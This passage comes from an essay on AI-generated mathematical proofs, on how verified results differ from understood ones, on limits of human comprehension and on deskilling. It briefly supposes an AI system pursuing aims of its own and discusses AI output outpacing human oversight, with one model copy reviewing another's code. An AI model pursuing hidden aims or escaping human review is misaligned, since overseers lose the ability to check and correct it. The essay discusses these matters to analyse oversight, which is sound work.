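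International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* set out the usual conditions for a prize when the claim appeared: publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. These conditions date from a time when mathematicians normally checked proofs by reading them, and the Lean files are not a conventional paper, so the conditions aren't a sign that the institute doubts the computer checks.

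### What a formal proof can miss

A formal proof gives no assurance about an accompanying paper unless someone has checked that the two match. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows why this check matters. The Millennium Prize problem on these equations concerns whether a smoothly flowing fluid can reach a point where they stop giving a sensible answer. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. It released both a paper and a Lean proof.

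In a study published on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code does prove a solution, so the result will probably stand. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

If so, people have been studying a different proof from the one the computer checked. A mathematician could spend months learning from a flawed argument, believing that Lean had ruled out errors. The two long accounts of the Riemann proof need the same comparison with the code.

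Many of OpenAI's other results have no formal proof. On 6 October the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, according to The Next Web. Later reports counted 719 manuscripts (Mehta) and 706 significant results (Understanding AI). The release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Specialists who can follow the arguments still have to check those results.

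Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the foundation of particle physics. The Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory makes mathematical sense and that its particles can't have arbitrarily small masses. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved the first part, that the theory exists. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

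## What understanding adds to a verified answer

Mathematicians can now build on the Riemann hypothesis as an established fact, although none of them can yet fully explain its proof. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, the computer scientist Heidari and the philosopher Mohseni (2026) imagine this situation spreading to all of science. Their paper opens with an oracle that correctly answers any question, whether about a vaccine, a conjecture or the structure of a protein, but gives no explanations. They think people should use its answers, and ask whether anyone would still have a reason to do science. That depends on what understanding is and what people can do with it.

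### Knowledge and understanding

A person can know something because a reliable source told them. A woman whose doctor says she is anaemic knows that she is anaemic, and can tell her employer so in a sentence. Understanding is harder to pass on. A good teacher can help, but the woman has to grasp for herself how iron, blood and tiredness are connected.

The Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. Physicists who understand the theory of gases can see at once that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. A student who only knows how to put numbers into the formula can get the right pressure, but may not notice when a mistake produces an absurd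 one. For de Regt, intelligibility depends on the scientists' skills as well as on the theory. A machine-made theory that baffles today's physicists might therefore make sense to people with different training.

Philosophers disagree about whether science needs this skill to progress. Alexander Bird argued in 2007 that progress is the accumulation of knowledge, so every correct answer from the oracle would count. Finnur Dellsén replied in 2016 that science progresses when scientists grasp how to explain or predict more of the world. For example, he counts Einstein's 1905 explanation of why tiny particles jitter in a liquid as progress, even though the evidence for molecules was then too weak for Einstein to know he was right.

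In a 2009 paper, Paul Humphreys, who studied computer simulations, called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. The process is essentially opaque if no human could ever know them all. A weather simulation with trillions of additions is essentially opaque because nobody lives long enough to follow it. But a forecaster may still understand why the simulation predicts rain, so understanding a result doesn't always require following every step.

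In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston argued that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do it. In the 1970s he had proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, though Thurston didn't think it was exhausted. He concluded that he had given his colleagues answers when they wanted his way of thinking, and he worked differently in his next field. His theorems were correct and a person had written them, so errors or machine authorship can't explain why people left.

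### Heidari and Mohseni's account

Most arguments for keeping people in science point to AI's mistakes, and so they weaken as AI improves. Heidari and Mohseni instead assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They still hold that science has an indispensable aim which AI can't meet by itself, namely human understanding that a community shares and passes on. They divide understanding into three abilities:

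- Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, including its assumptions, methods and limits.
- Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a claim and, if necessary, reject it.
- Capability retention is a community's ability to keep doing the work without depending wholly on one AI system.

Epidemiologists might be able to explain an AI system's model of an epidemic but fail to spot a bad assumption in it. They might also be unable to build another model if the company that provides the system withdrew it. Heidari and Mohseni think comprehension will often survive heavy use of AI, but that the abilities to spot flaws and to work without the system are in more danger.

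No single scientist has to understand everything, as long as the group as a whole can check and contest the result. One may know the statistics and another the virus. The group must also train successors who can notice when an old finding no longer applies.

The paper concludes from this aim that researchers may delegate a task to AI only if their community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims without the AI, and will keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes. By this test, AI can search for and screen the papers in a review of well-organised literature, because the understanding comes mainly from putting the findings together, but it can't replace an anthropologist living in a village, whose research method is the relationship with the villagers.

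A finding is verified, in the paper's terms, when someone has checked it by a method the community accepts, such as a repeat experiment or a formal proof. It is understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Four rules would apply to findings that are verified but not understood:

1. A paper reporting a result found by AI states whether any person can explain why it holds.
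2. An argument that relies on such a result says so. Theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would carry this notice for now.
3. Funders pay for the work of explaining these results, and universities give credit for it.
4. Researchers start with the results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that bear on what society should pursue.

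Under these rules, doctors could prescribe an AI-discovered drug as soon as trials showed that it worked. The published paper would say that nobody knew why it worked, and later papers could not quietly treat the mechanism as settled. The share of a field's verified findings that people understand would also be a rough measure of how much the field depends on AI.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding comes in degrees, but the label has only two values. A specialist might be able to explain the central idea of a proof but defend only half its steps, and the rules don't specify how to label that result. The label is easier to enforce than a ban on AI, though, because a reviewer can ask an author to explain the result but can't see whether the author privately consulted a chatbot.

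The paper itself passes that kind of test. According to its disclosure, Claude suggested the wording of the two-part test, and Heidari adopted it with minor changes. This is consistent with the framework, under which people must be able to answer for a claim but don't have to have written every word.

### Whether people can do without it

However, people can rely on a treatment or design without fully understanding how it works. Surgeons used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) reports that some scientists who model aircraft wings admit they can't fully explain their own models, although other experts say that fluid dynamics explains them well enough. Either way, manufacturers test the wings in wind tunnels.

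Most people also routinely trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow. The philosopher Ortmann argued in 2025 that relying on AI is no different, and requires only that the AI has proved reliable. Waiting to understand a result can also do harm. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, withholding it for three years while researchers worked out its mechanism would lead to 30,000 preventable deaths.

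Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use a treatment that has passed its trials, so the example counts against a stricter position than theirs. They would even let AI do the research without anyone following it, but only in an extreme emergency. The people affected or their representatives would have to decide democratically to suspend the requirement, disclose that they had done so, and prioritize the results for later explanation.

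The rest of the objection is about money and staff. If a laboratory spends five years explaining a drug that already works, it can't use the same money and staff to look for a treatment for a disease that has none. Heidari and Mohseni concede this tradeoff and say the value of understanding justifies it. They offer no way to calculate when it would not, and a patient waiting for the next drug could reasonably disagree.

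One reply to the argument about experts is that someone in the community understands what the expert understands. A patient can question the doctor, and another doctor can contest the diagnosis. If no person understands an AI system's answer, there is nobody to ask. This is a real difference, but the reply doesn't account for anaesthesia, which no expert could fully explain for a century.

Doctors were right to use anaesthetics such as chloroform before anyone understood them, but patients were harmed by what doctors didn't understand. From 1848, apparently healthy patients sometimes died suddenly under chloroform, and for decades doctors disputed whether the breathing or the heart failed first. In 1911 the British anaesthetist Goodman Levy showed in cats that a light dose could cause a fatal heart rhythm, so a doctor who gave less chloroform to be safe could be increasing the danger. Levy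 could not say why chloroform makes people unconscious, but he understood enough to explain the deaths.

Heidari and Mohseni also argue that people need understanding in order to check the AI. A system that has been accurate so far may fail in a new field or pursue aims of its own, and a check that relies entirely on the same system proves little. But people can check a result independently without understanding it, as they do with the proof checker Lean and with randomised drug trials. Someone has to understand how proof checkers and trials work, so the argument is a strong reason to preserve that knowledge, but a weaker reason to explain every drug and theorem.

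Another objection is that scientists have always given up some understanding. Few researchers, for example, could now do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that the people who built the software still understood those tasks, whereas AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it, and can also take over the criticism that would have exposed its errors. This answer is convincing where AI does both the task and the criticism, but less so where it only replaces another routine calculation.

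They consider two further proposals: counting AI systems as members of the scientific community, and letting an AI that knew people's values perfectly choose the research questions. They reply to the first that if only machines held the knowledge, people would be acting on a world they could not explain or argue about. They compare the second to an election, where announcing a computer's prediction of the winner would not replace the vote, even if the prediction were certain to be right. This comparison is a good argument for letting people choose the goals of research, but a weaker one for requiring them to understand the results, since voters can decide to fund a cancer cure without knowing any biology.

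Scientists who understand a theory can find its errors, use it as an analogy for new hypotheses, connect it to other fields and recognise where it stops working (Jeannot, *The Industrialization of Research*, 2026). Most of these uses go beyond what the original check covered. People can reasonably do without an explanation when they use a result under the conditions it was tested under, failures show up quickly, and they can stop using it. An aircraft wing that has passed its tests nearly meets these criteria. People need an explanation much more when they extend a result to new conditions, when harm takes years to appear, or when many other findings depend on it.

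### Illusions of understanding

Labels and priorities are useful only if people can tell whether they understand something, and often they can't. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes 2002 experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items and rated their understanding of them again, and the ratings fell. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. One likely reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that they confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works.

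*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI will make scientists prone to the same mistake. In earlier experiments, people who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. People who searched the internet for explanations also overrated what they knew. Similarly, a scientist whose AI model predicts correctly may believe that the model has explained something. Messeri and Crockett add that a whole field may believe it is exploring every testable hypothesis when it is exploring only those that AI tools can test. They say it may also believe that AI has no point of view, when AI reflects the views of its developers and those in its training data.

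Their paper was a warning based on older research, and later tests have had mixed results. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies, of 246 and 452 people, that used logic problems like those in American law school admission tests. In the first study, AI raised scores by about three points, but people who used it still overestimated their results by about four points. Participants estimated their scores rather than their understanding, so the studies support the warning only indirectly.

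*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) came closer by measuring both how well people thought they understood and how well they did on a test. In the study, 85 students and recent graduates each used one of four chatbots to learn an academic concept. Users of an ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 on the test. Those whose chatbot had them explain the concept rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36, though the difference in scores could be due to chance. On a harder logic puzzle, users of a chatbot that gave hints did clearly better than users of the ordinary one. Everyone in the study used AI, so it can't show whether people would have been less overconfident with a textbook.

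Explanations alone can make people feel they understand. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people rated how well different texts helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. They rated highest the explanations that were generated separately after the answer and had no connection to the AI's reasoning. Studies that measure only how well people think they understand therefore prove little about how well they actually do. One such study is *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), in which AI-written explanations raised 128 people's ratings of their own understanding.

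In other experiments, people judged their own understanding more realistically. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants for *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Participants used either a chatbot or a search engine to research practical topics, such as how to grow a vegetable garden. The chatbot users learned less deeply, and they said so. In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI*, people rated their understanding of a pharmacy service that prepares drugs for intravenous drips. When staff ran the service, the average rating fell from 5.65 to 4.51 after people tried to explain it. When AI ran it, the average began at 3.30 and barely moved, because people had not overestimated their understanding to begin with.

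AI can also teach people a lot. *The calculator analogy* cites four large reviews from 2025, which found that using language models was generally associated with moderate to large gains in student learning. The illusion of understanding seems most likely when a chatbot supplies a fluent, finished answer and nobody asks the reader to do anything with it. None of these tests involved leading scientists judging results in their own field. Shiffrin and colleagues argue that scientists overrate their understanding even without AI, and that many misunderstand linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. An author's statement that a result is understood would therefore need testing too, and asking for a written explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil did, is a simple way to start.

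### When the dice change

A problem that the diarist Samuel Pepys sent to Isaac Newton in 1693 shows what understanding adds to a correct answer. Pepys asked which of three results was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that it was the first. The last column of the table is for dice loaded so that a six comes up a quarter of the time.

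| Bet | Chance with fair dice | Chance with loaded dice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one six from six dice | 66.5% | 82.2% |
| At least two sixes from twelve dice | 61.9% | 84.2% |
| At least three sixes from eighteen dice | 59.7% | 86.5% |

Suppose two gamblers both have Newton's answer, but only one understands it. With fair dice they make the same bet and do equally well. When someone swaps in the loaded dice, the gambler who only trusts the answer stays with six dice, which is now the worst of the three bets.

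The other gambler knows that every bet requires at least a sixth of the dice to show a six. Fair dice produce exactly that share on average, and the chance of reaching it falls towards a half as the number of dice grows. The loaded dice show a six a quarter of the time on average, which is more than she needs. Using more dice now helps, because it makes a share below a sixth less likely. She switches to eighteen dice without calculating anything, which is the skill de Regt describes.

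The first gambler could ask Newton again, just as a scientist could ask the oracle another question. But he would need to realise that the loading mattered and that changing the dice's colour would not. Otherwise, he would have to ask about every change or guess which ones were important.

Newton might have had trouble here. Shiffrin and colleagues report that his explanation for his correct answer was faulty and would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. He could have calculated the odds for the loaded dice, but his explanation would have given him no reason to think he needed to.

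## Whether the gap is a difference of kind or of quantity

Anyone willing to spend an afternoon on Pepys's dice can learn why loading them changes the best bet. To understand a machine's result, people might need only more time and memory, which they can get, or they might lack an ability that no amount of study would give them. Philosophers and physicists argued about whether human understanding has such a limit long before any machine proved a famous theorem.

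### Deutsch's case for quantity

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the passage.

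Deutsch starts from the universality of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape by following a list of rules. With the right rules and enough tape, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. A laptop and a supercomputer therefore differ in speed and memory, but not in what they could eventually compute. Deutsch applies this to aliens too, telling Naval (2024) in *The Deutsch Files II*, "They can have computers that are faster and have more memory, but that's it." A person with pencil and paper can also follow Turing's rules, so Deutsch counts the human brain as universal.

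Deutsch then considers what it would mean for another mind to understand something that people can't. If its advantage is speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper. If it has something that no automation could supply, then part of the world makes sense only to superhumans. He thinks that idea is an appeal to the supernatural, as arbitrary as the myth of Persephone, which the Greeks used to explain winter.

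The step from computing to understanding needs defending. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese answering written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers are perfect, but he has no idea what they mean. Someone who worked through an alien's reasoning by hand could be in the same position. The work would also take far too long. At one operation a second, a person would need about 31,700 years to do what a computer running at a trillion operations a second does in one second.

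Rees makes a similar objection in Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*. He accepts that any process is computable in principle, but says computing something is different from having "an insightful comprehension of it". His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern that a computer can draw from a few lines of instructions, though nobody could picture it from the instructions alone.

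Deutsch thinks people have a second kind of universality beyond that of computers, the ability to create new explanations of any sort, but he doesn't claim that every computer understands what it computes. Deutsch (2019) finds this explanatory ability in early humans, who could learn complicated skills from their elders only by guessing the purpose of each action, such as cutting a groove in wood and filling it with dry kindling. His position also has a physical basis. If an alien's brain can understand a theory, some program does the understanding, and a human brain with enough extra memory could run that program.

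But the man in Searle's room follows a program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding Chinese. To understand the alien's theory, a person would have to reorganise their thinking around it, as a physics student does over several years. Turing's result doesn't show that a human brain can always do this. Deutsch's claim about explanation is therefore a further conjecture, which he supports with the successes of science so far.

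### McGinn's and Bostrom's case for kind

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the standard statement of the opposing view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. He presumes, for example, that monkeys can never understand electrons. Human brains are also biological organs, so he argues that "total cognitive openness is not guaranteed for human beings". McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people will never be able to understand that property.

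In his paper, McGinn replies to the charge of appealing to the supernatural. He imagines a creature whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It might see ice melt and wonder why, but it could never understand the answer because it could never form the idea of an atom. The melting would still have an ordinary explanation. Something can therefore have an ordinary explanation that one kind of mind can't reach, so Deutsch is wrong to treat "people can't explain it" as equivalent to "it has no explanation".

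The imaginary creature doesn't show that people have a limit like this, since people did think of atoms. McGinn calls the long failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and then argues that neither looking inward nor studying the brain could reveal the property that would explain it. Even if he is right about consciousness, his argument is hard to apply to a formal proof, because people can read every definition and step in it.

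The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea of a difference in kind to machines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, he distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, but it need not be faster at the work people can do.

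In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo define a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". This definition is nearly circular, so the explanation depends mostly on Bostrom's comparisons between people and other animals, and between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. Someone with congenital amusia, for example, may have normal hearing but never recognise a familiar tune, however often they hear it. They could still identify the tune by comparing its written notes with those in a songbook, but they wouldn't have the experience of recognising it.

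Bostrom's position is closer to Deutsch's than it first appears. He distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building a better mind. Each of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so in the long run all three can do the same things. Deutsch's argument is about this long run, whereas a mathematician trying to read a machine's proof this year is limited by what she can do directly.

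### Whether people are like chimpanzees

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) found McGinn's comparison with monkeys unconvincing. A monkey can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it can't understand the question either, so it isn't puzzled. But people understand the questions they have failed to answer. Dennett asked McGinn for an example of a creature that could definitely understand some question but never its answer.

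He also objected that McGinn considered only the unaided brain. Such a brain probably can't grasp long division, let alone calculus, but people learned to do part of their thinking on paper. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) extends this point to institutions. Perhaps no single scientist knows every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists detected in 2012, but the scientific community does. Chimpanzees have no comparable way to leave an unfinished calculation for others to complete.

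Boudry and his co-authors imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago to show how misleading it can be to study brains alone. The aliens note that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that people will never understand curved space-time. People now understand it with brains that have barely changed. Boudry and his co-authors suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, with rigid limits, while people are more like programmable computers. They say that anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery should show that no possible combination of tools would help to solve it.

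Nobody could meet that demand, since it covers tools that don't exist yet. But that doesn't prove there is no limit. The history of science is a list of things people came to understand, so it can't include ideas that nobody could form. As a commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out, people who reached such a limit could at most notice that they were confused.

Language and writing make the chimpanzee comparison a poor guide to what humanity could eventually understand, but they have done less to increase how much one person can think about at once. A physicist with a library can still hold only a few ideas in mind at a time, and needs years of training to learn what earlier physicists discovered. Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to resemble a swamp more than a wall, with each advance taking more effort but no definite point where progress stops. Even so,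 a result that takes 300 years to understand would be out of reach for people alive today.

### Following the steps without seeing the whole

A middle position is that people may have a correct theory they can't make sense of. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) argues that McGinn overlooks this possibility. McGinn gives reasons to expect the true theory of consciousness to baffle people, then concludes that they can't have the theory at all. But mathematicians can calculate that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners and 32 edges, though probably none of them can picture one.

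Quantum mechanics is a more important example. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet Richard Feynman, one of its greatest experts, said that nobody understood it. Boudry and colleagues reply that physicists improve with practice. A beginner has to trust the mathematics, while an expert often knows roughly what answer to expect and can sense when a result is wrong. Physicists can also explain, contest and extend the theory. By that standard they understand a good deal of it, even if they can't picture what it describes.

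A long argument can be hard to grasp even when it contains no strange ideas. A reader could confirm that each of the 76,000 lines in a proof is valid and still not know which lines matter. Mathematicians deal with this by naming a group of steps and treating it as a single idea. This works only if the argument divides into such groups.

The best moves in some chess endings seem to have no simple explanation. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to find the best move in every position with up to seven pieces. In one of these positions, one side can force checkmate but needs more than 500 moves. A computer can confirm every move, but no one has found a plan that explains most of them. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of similar, shorter endings that a grandmaster would play them no better than a beginner. More study may reveal patterns, but simple ones may not exist.

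### When nothing shorter will do

Computer scientists define how far a text can be compressed as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print the first million digits of pi. The results of a million coin tosses are almost certainly incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the full list can print them.

Counting shows that most texts cannot be printed by a program much shorter than the text itself. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different strings of 1,000 binary digits, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs with fewer than 990 digits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten digits shorter than the string.

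*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin to apply this idea to nature. In a completely random world, the shortest description of any event would be the event itself, and there would be no laws to discover. Physicists can predict how a gas expands without tracking every particle because most of the detail makes no difference. Li concludes that "the world is understandable because it is compressible". This explains why science works at all, but it doesn't mean that every important fact has a short explanation.

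Some theorems have no short proof. Suppose that every provable statement of *n* symbols had a proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols. A computer could then determine whether any given statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every statement, so some provable statements must need longer proofs. The same argument works for any other formula that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows.

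This partly meets Dennett's challenge. Any reader with a limited lifespan, human or machine, can understand some questions whose shortest proofs are too long for it to finish reading. But a faster reader with more memory would get further, so the result supports a permanent gap but not a difference in kind.

It also doesn't show that any particular theorem is out of reach. The limit holds for a fixed set of axioms, and Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that stronger axioms can make some proofs far shorter. There is also no general way to recognise incompressible texts. Chaitin proved that any fixed, consistent set of axioms can show that a text has no shorter description only if the text is below a certain length. Showing that a 76,000-line proof was the shortest possible would require ruling out every shorter one, and there are far too many for any computer to try.

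A short description also isn't always clear. The instructions for drawing the Mandelbrot set are short but reveal little about its shape. A good textbook may be much longer than the shortest correct proof, because the author adds examples and reasons that a computer doesn't need.

### One reader or a hundred

Alpöge joked that a written version of the Riemann proof would take 250,000 pages, but the figure can still serve as an example. A person reading ten pages a day would need 25,000 days, or about 68 years, to finish. If a hundred people split the work evenly, each would have 2,500 pages and, at the same pace, would finish in 250 days.

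At that point the 100 readers could jointly vouch for every page, though a computer can do that more reliably. None of them would understand the argument, because each would have read only 1% of it. If each reader then wrote a ten-page summary, reading the other 99 summaries would take another 99 days. Not counting the time spent writing, everyone would know one part in detail and the rest in outline within a year.

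Such a group could reasonably claim to understand the proof. If an outsider questioned a step, one of the readers could explain it, and the others would know how much of the proof depended on it. Dennett calls this "distributed comprehension", and Boudry and colleagues consider it the normal condition of science.

Ten-page summaries may be enough if later parts of the proof use only a few results from each earlier part, however long the work that produced them. But if every page depended on thousands of details scattered through the others, the summaries would have to be almost as long as the originals, and each reader would again need 68 years to read them. Together, the hundred readers could then understand every page without understanding the proof as a whole.

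Mathematicians have divided up a very long proof before. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred authors and more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, declared it complete in 1983, but one part relied on an unfinished manuscript, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not fill that gap until 2004. The specialists could explain the overall strategy, but dividing up the work had made it easier to miss a gap. Readers of a computer-checked proof don't have to worry about missing steps and can concentrate on explaining it.

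The real task may be much smaller than the example. Saha estimates that a readable proof would be 1,000 to 10,000 pages long. At ten pages a day, one person could read 1,000 pages in just over three months and 10,000 in under three years. Research mathematics can be much slower to read, but even at one page a day, 1,000 pages would take less than three years.

### Whether volume comes first

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output at companies that develop AI could overwhelm human oversight "long before AI is able to create output that is beyond expert understanding". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code.

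Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts as roon said that staff had little choice but to have a second copy of Astra read what the first had written. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

One reason to expect volume to become a problem before depth is that a company can double its output by running twice as many copies of a model, while deeper work requires a better model. The company can't double the number of expert readers nearly as quickly. The persuasion experiments also suggest a difference of quantity, since AI lost its lead over elite debaters when the researchers limited its speed and the length of its replies.

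The staff comments are weaker evidence. They show that two employees at one company saw people reading less code, but not whether the code would have been easy to understand. Selsam also said that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models. If people lose the ability to read code because they have stopped reading it, code that was once just too much to read can also become too hard for them to understand, even though the code itself is no harder.

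Mathematics may also be an exception to the order that Bodkin and colleagues expect. A company's software consists of thousands of mostly ordinary pieces, but a single proof could be too deep for its readers to understand, even if the AI produced nothing else.

### How to tell the two apart

If long machine proofs can be shortened into versions that people can read, that is a sign that the gap is one of quantity. The Riemann proof shrank to 0.4% of its length within days, which is good evidence that the first obstacle was quantity, but doesn't show whether people can read the shortened proof. The version designed for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, which suggests that cutting lines past a certain point makes a proof harder to follow.

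A proof that nobody has managed to make short isn't necessarily deep. In 1997 four mathematicians published a new proof of the four-colour theorem with 633 arrangements to check, where Appel and Haken had needed well over a thousand. Nobody has since found a generally accepted proof that a person can check unaided. But the work left to the computer is only long and repetitive, and more of it wouldn't make the theorem harder to understand.

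A better test would check separately whether specialists understand the parts of a machine's proof and whether they understand the whole. They would first study ten pages, with as much time as they wanted and someone to answer their questions. If they could explain, contest and extend those pages, the pages would be within their understanding. To test their grasp of the whole, researchers would then change one assumption of the full theorem and ask them to predict which parts of the proof would fail. The researchers could check the predictions by compiling the altered proof in Lean.

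If specialists' predictions improved with months of study, the gap would be one of quantity. If it were a difference in kind, specialists would master every part of the proof, but their predictions about the whole would still be no better than guesses after years of work. An AI system that hadn't written the proof would nevertheless predict the failures reliably. Even that result would leave open whether new concepts or better teaching could help.

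Early signs suggest that the gap is one of quantity for the Riemann proof. Rubinstein could outline its central argument within ten days of the announcement, although he needed AI's help.

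## How people lose the skill to check

Rubinstein could outline the Riemann proof within days partly because he has studied the zeta function and related functions for decades. People can understand machine-made results only while some of them have that kind of training. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that maintained it. It can begin when experts stop practising, when newcomers never learn, or when organisations stop asking anyone to check the results.

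### Experts who stop practising

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how operators in automated industrial plants can lose their skills. Computers handled normal running, and an operator stayed on duty to take over when something went wrong. An experienced operator can change a setting by hand with a few well-timed adjustments, and the plant moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner. Yet he has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual.

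Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators come to know a plant by acting on it and seeing the result, and that classroom teaching can't replace this. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring many of the automated plants, and she reported a concern that these plants depended on skills that later generations would not have.

People also struggle to keep watching an automated system. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no obvious way to tell which decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She suggested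 letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice.

Later evidence from aviation suggests that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than they were used to. The pilots could still handle the aircraft, though some were rusty. They had more trouble with the kind of skills a person mostly relies on to check a machine: keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

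### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

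Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the change and the three months after it, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

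The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are the most likely to become cancer, barely changed.

The study had no comparison centre that never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation as a possible cause. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take patients from waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. These patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no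 record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths.

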